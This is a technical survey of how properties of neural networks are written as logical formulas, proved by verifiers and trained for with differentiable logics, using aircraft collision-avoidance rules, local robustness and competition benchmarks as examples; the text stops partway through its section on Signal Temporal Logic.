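# Specifying and verifying learned systems: open questions, and whether differentiable logics are expressive enough

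## What does it mean to specify, train for and verify a property of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training program adjusts the constants until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Neural networks classify images, control drones and, in experimental systems, advise aircraft on how to avoid one another. In uses like collision avoidance, engineers know some things the network must never do, but a good score on test examples does not guarantee that it will never do them.

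A *specification* is a logical formula that states what a network must do. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a particular trained network satisfies the formula. Networks trained only on examples often fail this check, so researchers also use the formula in training. To do this, they write it in a *differentiable logic*, which has a syntax for formulas and a rule that turns each formula into a real-valued function that training can reduce. Researchers don't yet know how much of what engineers want to require can be expressed in such a logic.

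### A network, its scores and its training

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the standard definition of a neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. When the network chooses among options, the last layer produces a score, or *logit*, for each option, and the option with the highest score is the network's answer.

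Consider a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores three pieces of advice: "left", "right" and "clear", which means no turn is needed. With an intruder 0.8 km away, the scores are clear 2.0, left 1.5 and right 0.5, so the advice is "clear". The softmax function converts scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, which here gives 55%, 33% and 12%.

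Training needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the output is bad. The usual prediction loss for a choice among options is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the training data list "left" as the right advice for this input, the loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.1. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss would change with each weight and bias, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. Here the step would tend to raise the "left" score and lower the other two. Training repeats this step many times over the whole data set.

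The example is a simplified version of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the field's oldest benchmark. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, describes how 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The real networks have five outputs because they distinguish weak turns from strong ones, and the system chooses the action with the lowest score.

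### Writing the rule as a formula

Most specifications in this field have one form:

> ∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x))

For every input x, if P is true of x, then Q is true of the network's output f(x). P is the *precondition*, which restricts the inputs, and Q is the *postcondition*, which restricts the outputs. For the collision-avoidance network, a sensible rule is that when an intruder is nearer than 1 km, "clear" must not beat both turns:

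> ∀x. distance(x) < 1 km → (left(x) ≥ clear(x) ∨ right(x) ≥ clear(x))

The symbol ∨ means "or". At the input above the distance is 0.8 km, so the precondition is true. But 1.5 is less than 2.0 and so is 0.5, which makes both halves of the postcondition false. The network breaks the rule at this input, and a single such input is enough to make the whole formula false. (A tie would satisfy the formula, so whoever builds the system has to make sure that ties go to the turn.)

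The rule does not prescribe which way to turn. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, regard this as typical of controllers, because engineers want to forbid the unsafe action and leave the rest to the network. The resulting postcondition contains an "or". The precondition is usually simpler and gives each input a lower and an upper bound, which together form a box in the input space. Here the distance runs from 0 to 1 km, and the other inputs cover their full ranges.

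In image recognition, the box is normally tiny and sits around one image x̂. The most studied property there is *local robustness*, which requires that the output change by at most δ if no pixel changes by more than ε. This fits the same form, with "x is within ε of x̂" as P and "f(x) is within δ of f(x̂)" as Q. It constrains the network only near the chosen images, whereas the 1 km rule covers every encounter at close range.

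### Why accuracy does not bring the property with it

The prediction loss depends on finitely many examples, but the formula covers every point in a continuous region, and almost none of those points are in any data set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) concludes that networks cannot learn a property like robustness from data alone, and that somebody has to state it.

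A toy example from Bollig's notes shows the difficulty. Two networks have the same layout, with three ReLUs each. One computes the larger of two numbers exactly. The other has different weights and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so a tester might conclude that it also computes the larger number, with small errors. But for the inputs −5 and −5, all three ReLUs output zero, so the network returns only its final bias, 0.07, instead of −5.

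The same thing happens on a larger scale. Flinkow, Casadio and their co-authors trained a network that classified 99.30% of handwritten digits correctly. They then tested whether its outputs moved by at most 0.05 when each pixel moved by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This requirement held for 85.64% of test images under random changes, but for only 0.49% under the most damaging changes a search program could find. The test is harsh because a change of 0.3 per pixel is large, but Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. Their verifier could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of images on accurate, ordinarily trained networks. The gap between 85.64% and 0.49% also shows that random testing can miss most violations. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* still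 treats the absence of faults as unproven.

### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a trained network, with its weights fixed, and looks for a *counterexample*: an input for which P is true and Q is false. For the running rule, that is an encounter within 1 km where "clear" scores above "left" and also above "right". The search can end in three ways:

- The property holds: the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists.
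- The property fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it.
- There is no answer, because time ran out, the program crashed or the method was inconclusive.

The field's annual competition uses the same scheme. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, the third outcome earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. A wrong proof is far worse than no proof because people may rely on it.

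Proofs are possible because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes one of these cases for every ReLU, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether the property holds. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Verifiers avoid most of them by computing bounds on each ReLU's input. If the bounds show that the input is always positive, the verifier can ignore the case where the ReLU outputs zero. *Reluplex* reports that after considering both cases for about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled all the others.

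Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neural network verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case and some verification attempts will end without an answer. They also warn that most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Researchers have found inputs on which the running program violates a property that a verifier had proved for the exact model.

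### Putting the formula into the training

If a trained network breaks the rule, a verifier can only report it. *Property-driven training* tries to produce a network that obeys the rule, by adding a second loss to the first. In the notation of Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, slightly simplified, the training program looks for weights θ that solve

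> minimise over θ: average over (x̂, ŷ) of [ Lpred(f(x̂), ŷ) + λ · max over x in the region of Llog(f(x)) ]

Here x̂ is a training input, ŷ is its correct answer, and Lpred is the prediction loss. Llog is the *logical loss*, the number that a differentiable logic assigns to the postcondition at x, with lower values for outputs closer to satisfying it. The region is the set of inputs that the precondition allows. For local robustness this is a small box around x̂, while for the running rule it is every encounter within 1 km, whatever the training example. In the example, "left" falls 0.5 short of "clear" and "right" falls 1.5 short, and differentiable logics differ in how they merge these two shortfalls into one loss.

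The loss uses a maximum because the formula begins with "for every input". An average over the region would hide a rare bad encounter among thousands of good ones. The weight λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the examples. If λ is too small, the rule has no effect on training, and if it is too large, the network gets worse at its task. Flinkow, Capucci and their co-authors choose λ by comparing the sizes of the two losses' gradients, so that neither loss dominates.

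Computing the maximum exactly would amount to solving a verification problem at every training step, so training programs approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a search over inputs. The search starts at a point in the region, such as the encounter with the intruder at 0.8 km. With the weights fixed, it computes how the logical loss would change with a small increase in each input variable, such as distance or speed. Then it moves the point a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the step ends outside the region, at 1.05 km for instance, the program moves the point back to the edge at 1 km, which is the "projection" in the name. After a set number of steps, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss at the point the search found. Then the search begins again on the changed network.

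PGD follows the local slope of the loss uphill, so it can stop at a local peak and miss a worse input elsewhere. Programs therefore restart it from many points, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they find the worst input. For a drone controller, Flinkow, Casadio and their co-authors used 50 steps from each of 80 starting points. The worst loss PGD finds is never higher than the true worst loss, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst loss, as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan note in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*. For the 2026 competition, the team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the competing verifiers, proposed a set of synthetic problems, some with counterexamples meant to be hard for PGD to find.

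For the same reason, there are two ways to grade a trained network. *Attack-tested satisfaction* is the share of test cases for which an attack such as PGD finds no violation. *Verified satisfaction* is the share for which a verifier proves that no violation exists. Verified satisfaction can never exceed attack-tested satisfaction on the same cases, and it is often far lower.

### The cycle of training and verifying

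Casadio and colleagues describe a *continuous verification cycle*, in which engineers train a network, try to verify it, retrain it to satisfy the property if the proof fails, and verify it again. ACAS Xu provides an early example. One property required that, with a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, a network should output either "clear" or "weak left". The verifier found a counterexample, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers examined the behaviour and judged it acceptable, which shows that a counterexample can expose a fault in the formula as well as in the network.

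The cycle only makes sense if training and verification use the same formula, which is hard to achieve. A natural robustness property is that the right class keeps the highest score. This is either true or false, so it gives no useful gradient, and the designers of DL2, an early differentiable logic, instead trained for the right class to have a probability above 0.52. This is stricter, yet in Casadio and colleagues' experiments on images of clothing, training for it raised the verified share for the original property only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Cordeiro and colleagues want a single language from which a compiler produces both the loss and the verifier's query, and they describe a prototype called Vehicle that does this.

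### The questions of 2023

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, trained image classifiers with DL2 and with several fuzzy logics, which grade truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the logics raised the share of cases that met the constraint, usually with some loss of accuracy. The weight λ mattered so much that a bad choice could make a poor logic look better than a good one. They tried fifteen values of λ for each combination of data set, constraint and logic, and considered this too much computation for real applications.

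They ended with a list of problems for future work. One was the lack of specifications. Most properties in the literature concern robustness to slight perturbations, although a formula could also refer to the inside of a network, such as its weights and activations. They also doubted that fuzzy logics were the right kind of logic. Fuzzy logic deals with vagueness, whereas networks often output probabilities, so a probabilistic logic such as DeepProbLog might suit them better. (In their later paper the same authors widened this into a question about expressiveness in general, including "for all", "there exists" and properties that unfold over time.)

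The other two problems concern what happens after training. A logical loss affects the weights only during training, so a network in use cannot check its predictions against the constraint or attach a confidence score based on that check. The authors asked how to make the constraint available again at that stage. The second problem is that some systems keep learning after deployment, which changes the weights that a verifier treats as fixed. It is an open question whether training with a logical loss could help show that a property still holds after the network has been retrained.

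## Which properties of a learned system are worth writing in logic?

The open problems of 2023 began with a lack of specifications, yet formulas about networks are easy to invent. It is harder to find formulas that repay the effort of training for them and proving them. A property worth that effort passes four tests:

- Somebody can state it precisely, using numbers that the network receives or produces.
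- A violation would harm someone or break the system around the network.
- Training on examples alone does not secure it.
- A verifier can check it on a network of realistic size.

A property worth writing in logic must be useful as well as precise. Bollig gives a formula for "the network sorts its inputs", and a verifier could check a small network against it, but few people would want such a network because sorting needs no learning. "The network recognises dogs" is a useful property, but nobody can write the formula for it.

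### Local robustness

For a classifier, the usual formula requires the same class everywhere near a known input x̂, rather than a bounded change in the output:

> ∀x. ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x̂))

Here ‖x − x̂‖ is a distance, usually the largest change to any single pixel, and class(f(x)) is the class with the highest score. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of problems from the 2026 verification competition in which the inputs are small photographs and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

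The Lipschitz version of robustness limits the change in the output to at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖. Flinkow and colleagues point out that training for one version of robustness does not necessarily guarantee another, so an engineer who wants robustness still has to choose a formula.

### Rules from physics and domain knowledge

Rules are easier to write for controllers than for image classifiers, because a controller's inputs are physical quantities. The competition uses ten rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft:

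> ∀x. distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft ∧ own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s ∧ intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s → (COC < WL ∨ COC < WR ∨ COC < SL ∨ COC < SR)

COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four are the scores for weak and strong turns to the left and right. In metric units, the formula covers cases where the intruder is at least 17 km away and flies at 18 m/s or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 349 m/s or more. The network advises the action with the lowest score, and the formula requires only that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, so a network can satisfy it and still advise an unnecessary turn.

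Property 3 resembles the 1 km rule. It requires that the network not advise "clear" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The competition checks Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 problems.

Flinkow and colleagues wrote similar rules for a small gliding drone that steers by shifting its centre of mass. The drone should follow a sloping line, and the network's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. One rule makes it pitch down when it is far above the line:

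> ∀x. farAboveLine(x) → f(x) ≥ 0.187

An ordinarily trained controller obeyed this rule at 96.88% of randomly chosen points, but at only 34.38% when a search program looked for violations. Another rule requires the drone to pitch up when it is just above the line, moving fast and already pitching down quickly. The same controller broke that rule at every random point tested, so training on data alone did not teach it. The rule may also conflict with the training data, because training the controller to follow it more than tripled the controller's prediction error. If they do conflict, someone has to decide whether the data or the formula is wrong.

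Formulas can also come from the laws of physics. One set of networks in the competition predicts how to run an electricity grid, where, for example, the net power at each node must equal the sum of the flows in the lines that meet there. A prediction can't satisfy such an equation exactly, so the formula requires the worst error to stay below a tolerance.

### Relations between classes

Mistaking a shirt for a coat is a milder error for a clothing classifier than mistaking it for a boot. For images x close to a known picture of a shirt, a formula can require p_coat(x) ≥ p_boot(x), where p is the probability that the network assigns to a class.

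Flinkow and colleagues report an example from DL2, the early differentiable logic, that uses groups of classes. It adds up the probabilities of "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" into one number, p_people. One way to write the constraint is

> p_people(x) ≤ ε ∨ p_people(x) ≥ 1 − ε

so that the network is nearly sure either that the picture shows a person or that it does not. It may then still take a man for a boy, but is less likely to take him for a bicycle. The shirt formula is easier to check than this one. Softmax preserves order, so comparing two probabilities amounts to comparing two logits, whereas a sum of probabilities brings the exponentials into the proof.

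### Monotonicity, fairness and global robustness

Other properties compare two runs of a network. Monotonicity means that raising a certain input never lowers the output:

> ∀x, x′. (xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal) → f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Database software, for instance, has to estimate how many rows a query will return before running it. If a learned estimator gives a lower number for a broader query, the software may plan the query badly. The competition includes such networks.

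Bollig's fairness formula has the same structure. Let K be the set of inputs that may influence a decision on a loan, such as salary, and let the remaining inputs be sensitive ones such as gender. Then

> ∀x, x′. (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K) → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

One fairness property requires that two applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. It can be written precisely in logic, but it captures only part of what people mean by fairness. A network that never receives the applicant's gender automatically satisfies the property for gender, yet it can still disadvantage women through another input correlated with gender.

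Comparisons can also take too much computation to check. Bollig considers a network that predicts votes for a candidate from the ages of a group of people, where the order of the ages should make no difference. His formula lists every possible order, and ten people can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

*Global robustness* drops the known input x̂ and compares any two inputs that are close together:

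> ∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that local robustness cannot describe a relation of this kind, because it fixes one of the two runs in advance. For a classifier, however, "the same class" would be too strong as a postcondition. Two very close inputs can lie on opposite sides of a border between classes, so every classifier that uses more than one class on a connected input space violates this postcondition. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a fix, confidence-based robustness, which adds "the network is confident at x" to the precondition so that the class may change only near such a border.

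The two runs may also come from different networks. A company that compresses or retrains a network may want a proof that the new version gives nearly the same outputs as the old one. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) shows such a specification for two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1, whose first outputs may differ by at most 0.125. Writing comparisons like these is easier than turning them into a loss.

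### Controllers in a loop with their environment

A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so a good decision at each moment does not guarantee a safe flight. Engineers can prove safety over time with a *certificate*, a function B that marks some states of the system as acceptable by giving them values of zero or less. Let next(s) be the state that follows s when the controller acts. Then the formula is

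> ∀s. B(s) ≤ 0 → (safe(s) ∧ B(next(s)) ≤ 0)

A formula can state that every acceptable state is safe and is followed by another acceptable state. A system that satisfies this formula and starts in an acceptable state stays safe indefinitely, although the formula covers only a single step. One competition set, cersyve, checks learned certificates of this kind over the whole range of possible states, for tasks with two to six state variables.

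Stability has a similar formula. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a kind of energy, which falls at every step as the system moves towards its target: V(next(s)) < V(s). The competition includes a controller for a simulated quadrotor with such a function. The proof depends on next(s), though, and here a small neural network approximates the quadrotor's motion. The proof therefore applies only to that approximation, and somebody has to show separately that the real aircraft behaves similarly.

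### Conditions on internal activations

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write the precondition about the inside of the network. They noticed that images of the same class tend to switch on the same ReLUs, even when their pixels differ a lot. An *activation pattern* for a class is a set A of neurons that are on and a set D of neurons that are off, for at least a chosen share of the training images in that class. The specification is

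> ∀x. (every neuron in A is on ∧ every neuron in D is off) → class(f(x)) = i

This region can be large and irregular, unlike a small box around one image. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images.

Lowering the share of training images on which a neuron must behave the same way adds neurons to the pattern, which can exclude more images of other digits but also more images of the intended digit. When Geng and colleagues kept only the neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of a zero, the pattern matched 967 of the 980 test images of zeros and 20 images of other digits. When they lowered the share to 99%, it matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit.

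A proof that every match receives the class "zero" would guarantee that the network misclassifies the 20 matching images of other digits. The pattern comes from the network, so it describes how the network behaves but doesn't establish whether that behaviour is right. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest patterns that a verifier can still prove. These cover more inputs and show which neurons matter for the prediction, but they are also specific to one trained network.

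### What the competition checks

Alberti and colleagues criticise verification research for concentrating on a narrow set of properties, above all local robustness. They give two reasons for this focus. First, for images and text, it is often impractical or impossible to write a formula for the task itself, while the robustness formula always applies. Second, VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, was designed with local robustness in mind, and its first version allowed only simple constraints on the inputs and outputs of a single network.

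Ladner and colleagues do not sort the 2026 problems by kind of property, but their descriptions allow a rough tally. Each problem pairs one network with one specification.

| Kind of property | Sets | Problems | Share of problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local robustness, images | 10 | 1,147 | 32% |
| Local robustness, text | 1 | 1,080 | 30% |
| Domain rules and output ranges | 4 | 336 | 9% |
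| Controller safety and stability | 2 | 92 | 3% |
| Monotonicity and comparison of networks | 2 | 100 | 3% |
| Several kinds in one set | 3 | 376 | 10% |
| Artificial problems that test verifiers | 3 | 192 | 5% |
| No published description | 5 | 295 | 8% |

(The two sets in the row on monotonicity also lack a description, but their names make the property clear.)

Local robustness is by far the most common kind of property, whether we count problems (about 62%) or sets (11 of 30). The count of sets better reflects what determines the winner, because the competition gives each set equal weight. No set with a description concerns fairness, global robustness or internal activations.

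Until recently, anyone with a richer property had to change the network to fit the language. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so the proposers of the electricity problems added layers to the network that calculate each violation. Another team needed a postcondition that mentioned the inputs, so they added connections that copy the inputs to the output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits by letting a property refer to several networks, to several copies of one network and to values in hidden layers. Four sets in 2026, with 200 problems in total, existed only in the new version.

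A long list of benchmark problems is also weak evidence that the properties matter. The team that proposed the 1/255 problems removed images on which an attack succeeded or which a simple method could already verify. The electricity team adjusted its tolerances until a basic attack no longer found violations easily. These choices make a good contest, but they don't show how much change a user would need the network to withstand. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes the quality and relevance of some expert-written specifications in the competition as unclear. It proposes deriving specifications from existing programs for the same job, called reference algorithms. That is promising where a network replaces such a program, for example in choosing the quality of a video stream, but no such program exists for recognising a pedestrian.

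### For and against local robustness

The best argument for local robustness is that specifying it requires no knowledge of the task. Anyone with a classifier and a set of labelled inputs can write the formula, and many verifiers can check it. A lack of robustness can also have serious consequences. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise pedestrians because of slight changes in the image. As of June 2026, local robustness was still the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

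The main argument against specifying robustness only around known inputs is that a system in use receives new ones. Working with handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues altered a training image of a 1 and found that the network took it for an 8 at a distance of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. No verifier can prove robustness around that training image beyond 0.2, and a genuine test image of a 1 lay further away, so no such proof could cover it. Across the whole test set, neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the images, while activation patterns covered up to 84%. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* describes the neighbourhood approach as simple but "extremely overfitted".

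One could prove robustness around many more inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would ideally know whether a network is robust in every relevant neighbourhood, while most verifiers check one at a time. Faster verifiers would help, but "relevant" has no exact definition. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation, and that in most cases nobody can describe that set mathematically. Small regions around the training data are used as a substitute for it.

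Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of similarity. If a camera turns slightly, nearly every pixel changes while the scene stays the same. Some competition problems therefore describe the change in physical terms. In the MetaRoom set, the task is to verify whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. This is a better test, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

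The problem is worse for text. A program first turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier receives only those numbers. Nearly every list of pixel values is an image of some sort, but most lists of numbers are not the embedding of any sentence. Flinkow and colleagues warn that the ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence. A proof of robustness within that ball would then be correct but useless, because it would cover no other real sentence, and even a simple rewording could lie outside the ball.

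The safeNLP set, which supplies all the text problems in the tally, tries to avoid this. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence of the relevant class, its proposers generated variants with the same meaning, from misspellings to full paraphrases by a language model. They embedded the variants in a 30-dimensional space and took the smallest box that contained them all. The formula requires the classifier to assign the right class to every point in the box.

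This box is a clear improvement because it contains real sentences by construction. But a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and nobody knows what most of the box represents. If a sentence with a different meaning falls inside, the formula requires the classifier to give the wrong answer for it. The proof also covers only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons and assumes that the embedding program works correctly.

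Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for this mismatch between the things people want to talk about and the vectors a network receives. It arises even with simple data. If an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a specification normally allows every value in between, so the verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

### Perception and the missing specification

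The objection to formal specification is strongest for perception. A car should brake for pedestrians, but nobody can write a formula that determines from the pixels whether an image shows a pedestrian. Bollig remarks that if we could specify when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network. Geng and colleagues agree that specifying the right answer for every input is no easier than programming the solution by hand.

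Bollig answers that a specification can be partial. We can require a classifier's output to stay the same when an image changes slightly, without defining what a dog is. The ACAS Xu rules are also partial. This rebuts the claim that formal methods cannot be applied to perception, but it does not show that a system satisfying the partial rules is safe. For example, a network that labels every image a dog is perfectly robust.

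A second answer is to let another network provide the meaning. In the competition's cGAN set, a generator g receives a distance d and four numbers z that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network, h, estimates the distance from the image. The specification says, in simplified form,

> ∀d, z. (|d − d₀| ≤ ε ∧ z in a small box) → |h(g(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ δ

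where δ is slightly larger than ε. The formula is about distances to a vehicle and never mentions a pixel. The same approach works for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. With a generator in front of it, the combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading as inputs, and engineers can write rules about those. The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce from the allowed inputs. If the generator never learned to draw fog, the proof says nothing about fog.

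A formula could also use named concepts. Suppose a second network estimates how likely it is that an image shows a person:

> ∀x. person(x) ≥ 0.9 → brake(f(x))

Both VNN-LIB 2.0 and CAISAR can express properties of several networks. But the concept network has no formal specification either, so a proof would show that the two networks agree, not that either recognises people. The check is still useful when one team trained the concept network carefully and independently, because a person can inspect each counterexample to see where the networks disagree.

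The remaining answer is to specify the whole system, with properties such as "the car stops before it reaches anyone", which concern positions and speeds. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof of such a property into three steps. First, a verifier proves a property of the network's input and output vectors. A second proof shows that any network with this property also behaves as required in real units, once the surrounding code has converted its inputs and outputs. A third proof shows that any component that behaves this way keeps the whole program safe. For the collision-avoidance system, the first step would prove the 1 km rule in rescaled numbers, the second would prove the same rule in kilometres, and the third would prove that the two aircraft never come dangerously close.

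When the input comes from a camera, the argument must also relate the positions of real people to the network's input, and no formula does this. Engineers can instead assume, for instance, that the estimated distance to a person is never wrong by more than 2 m, and prove that the car stops in time whenever this is true. This still doesn't define a pedestrian in pixels, but engineers can test the 2 m bound on the road.

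## How does a differentiable logic turn a formula into a training loss?

A differentiable logic translates a formula from the inside out. It first turns each comparison, such as left(x) ≥ clear(x), into a number. Then it combines the numbers, with one rule for "and", another for "or" and so on, until a single number remains. Each rule has a slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can work back from the final number through the network's scores to its weights.

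The collision-avoidance rule, left ≥ clear ∨ right ≥ clear, is a good test case. In the encounter at 0.8 km, clear scored 2.0, left 1.5 and right 0.5, so left fell short of clear by 0.5 and right by 1.5.

The precondition, distance < 1 km, usually stays out of the loss calculation. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) explains that a limit on the input can produce a term of a very different size from the rest of the loss, so that the search for a counterexample reduces one term while making little progress on the other. DL2 therefore removes simple limits, such as boxes, from the formula and enforces them in the projection step of PGD.

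### Comparing two numbers

In DL2, the loss of "x ≤ y" is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't:

> L(x ≤ y) = max(x − y, 0)

Here x and y can be logits, probabilities, the activation of a single neuron or anything else that is differentiable almost everywhere. The two comparisons in the example have losses of 0.5 and 1.5. DL2 treats x = y as "x ≤ y and y ≤ x", which gives a loss of |x − y|. It treats x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", where the second condition adds a fixed penalty when the two numbers are equal and nothing otherwise. The penalty never guides training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but Fischer and colleagues prove that including it makes the loss zero exactly when the formula is true.

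Fuzzy logics, with their truth values from 0 to 1, usually come without a rule for comparing numbers. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues used

> truth(x ≤ y) = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05)

and took 1 minus the truth of the whole formula as the loss. The comparison for "left" gets 1 − 0.5/3.55, or about 0.859, and the one for "right" gets 1 − 1.5/2.55, or about 0.412.

DL2 measures the absolute size of a violation, while the fuzzy rule measures its relative size. DL2 gives 21 ≤ 20 a loss of 1 and 21000 ≤ 20000 a loss of 1000, whereas the fuzzy rule gives both about 0.024. This matters when a formula mixes units. If one comparison is in feet and another is in radians, the one in feet will dominate DL2's loss unless someone rescales them.

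The relative rule has its own weakness, because it depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the advice, the probabilities and DL2's shortfalls unchanged, but it lowers the fuzzy loss of the "left" comparison from 0.141 to 0.021. A network can therefore lower this loss a little by raising all its scores together, without becoming any safer. The 2023 experiments did not have this problem because they compared probabilities, which have a fixed scale.

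### "And" and "or"

The table gives the rules for two parts, a and b, which are losses in DL2 and degrees of truth in the other logics.

| Logic | Value of "true" | a and b | a or b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DL2 | 0 | a + b | a · b |
| Gödel | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | 1 | a · b | a + b − a · b |
| Yager, with p ≥ 1 | 1 | max(1 − ((1−a)^p + (1−b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) |
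| STL | any positive number | smooth version of min | smooth version of max |

DL2 adds losses for "and" because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. It multiplies losses for "or" because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. The example therefore has a loss of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Some later papers reverse DL2's signs so that larger numbers mean "more true", and the product then needs a minus sign in front.

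The gradient of this loss is −1.5 on "left", −0.5 on "right" and +2 on "clear". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises "left" three times as much as "right" and lowers "clear" even more. Each turn's gradient has the size of the other turn's shortfall, so under DL2 the turn with the smaller shortfall gets the larger increase. If training could move the scores directly, by a tenth of the gradient at each step, "left" would be at 1.65 and "clear" at 1.80 after one step, and at 1.775 and 1.66 after two. The rule would then hold, the loss would be zero and the scores would stop changing. Real training moves the weights instead, so the same step also changes the advice in other encounters.

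If the rule required both turns to beat "clear", DL2 would add the shortfalls to get 2.0 and would raise both turns equally. Two formulas that mean the same thing can give gradients to different parts, depending on how they are written. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a list of numbers that must all stay below b in size. If the formula compares b only with the largest number, the gradient corrects only that number. If it compares b with each number and joins the comparisons with "and", the gradient corrects every number that is too large, which makes the search much faster.

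The Gödel "or" keeps the larger truth value, 0.859, for a loss of about 0.141. Only "left" and "clear" get a gradient, and a small change in the score for "right" doesn't affect the loss. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, call such rules single-passing. Concentrating on the better option is reasonable for an "or", but using a single input is wasteful for an "and" over a thousand training examples. The computer evaluates all thousand and learns from only one, which may be a mislabelled picture or a genuine exception.

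The product "or" is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. It gives a truth value of 0.917 and a loss of about 0.083, which is the product of the two fuzzy losses, 0.141 × 0.588. So the product logic treats "or" as DL2 does, except that it multiplies relative shortfalls. Training on this loss raises both turns, "left" about twice as strongly as "right".

Łukasiewicz's "or" fails on this example. It adds 0.859 and 0.412 to get 1.271, then caps the result at 1. The loss and gradient are therefore both zero, even though the network is breaking the rule. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) defines two pairs of connectives for each fuzzy logic. The "or" above belongs to one pair; in the other, "and" is min and "or" is max. With max as its "or", Łukasiewicz gives the same loss as Gödel, so an engineer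 who chooses "Łukasiewicz logic" also has to specify which "or" to use.

### The STL connectives

Signal Temporal Logic describes how signals, such as a robot's position, should behave over time. Its traditional rule scores a comparison by its margin, so x ≤ y scores y − x, which is positive if the comparison is true and negative if it is false. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores, and "or" takes the maximum.

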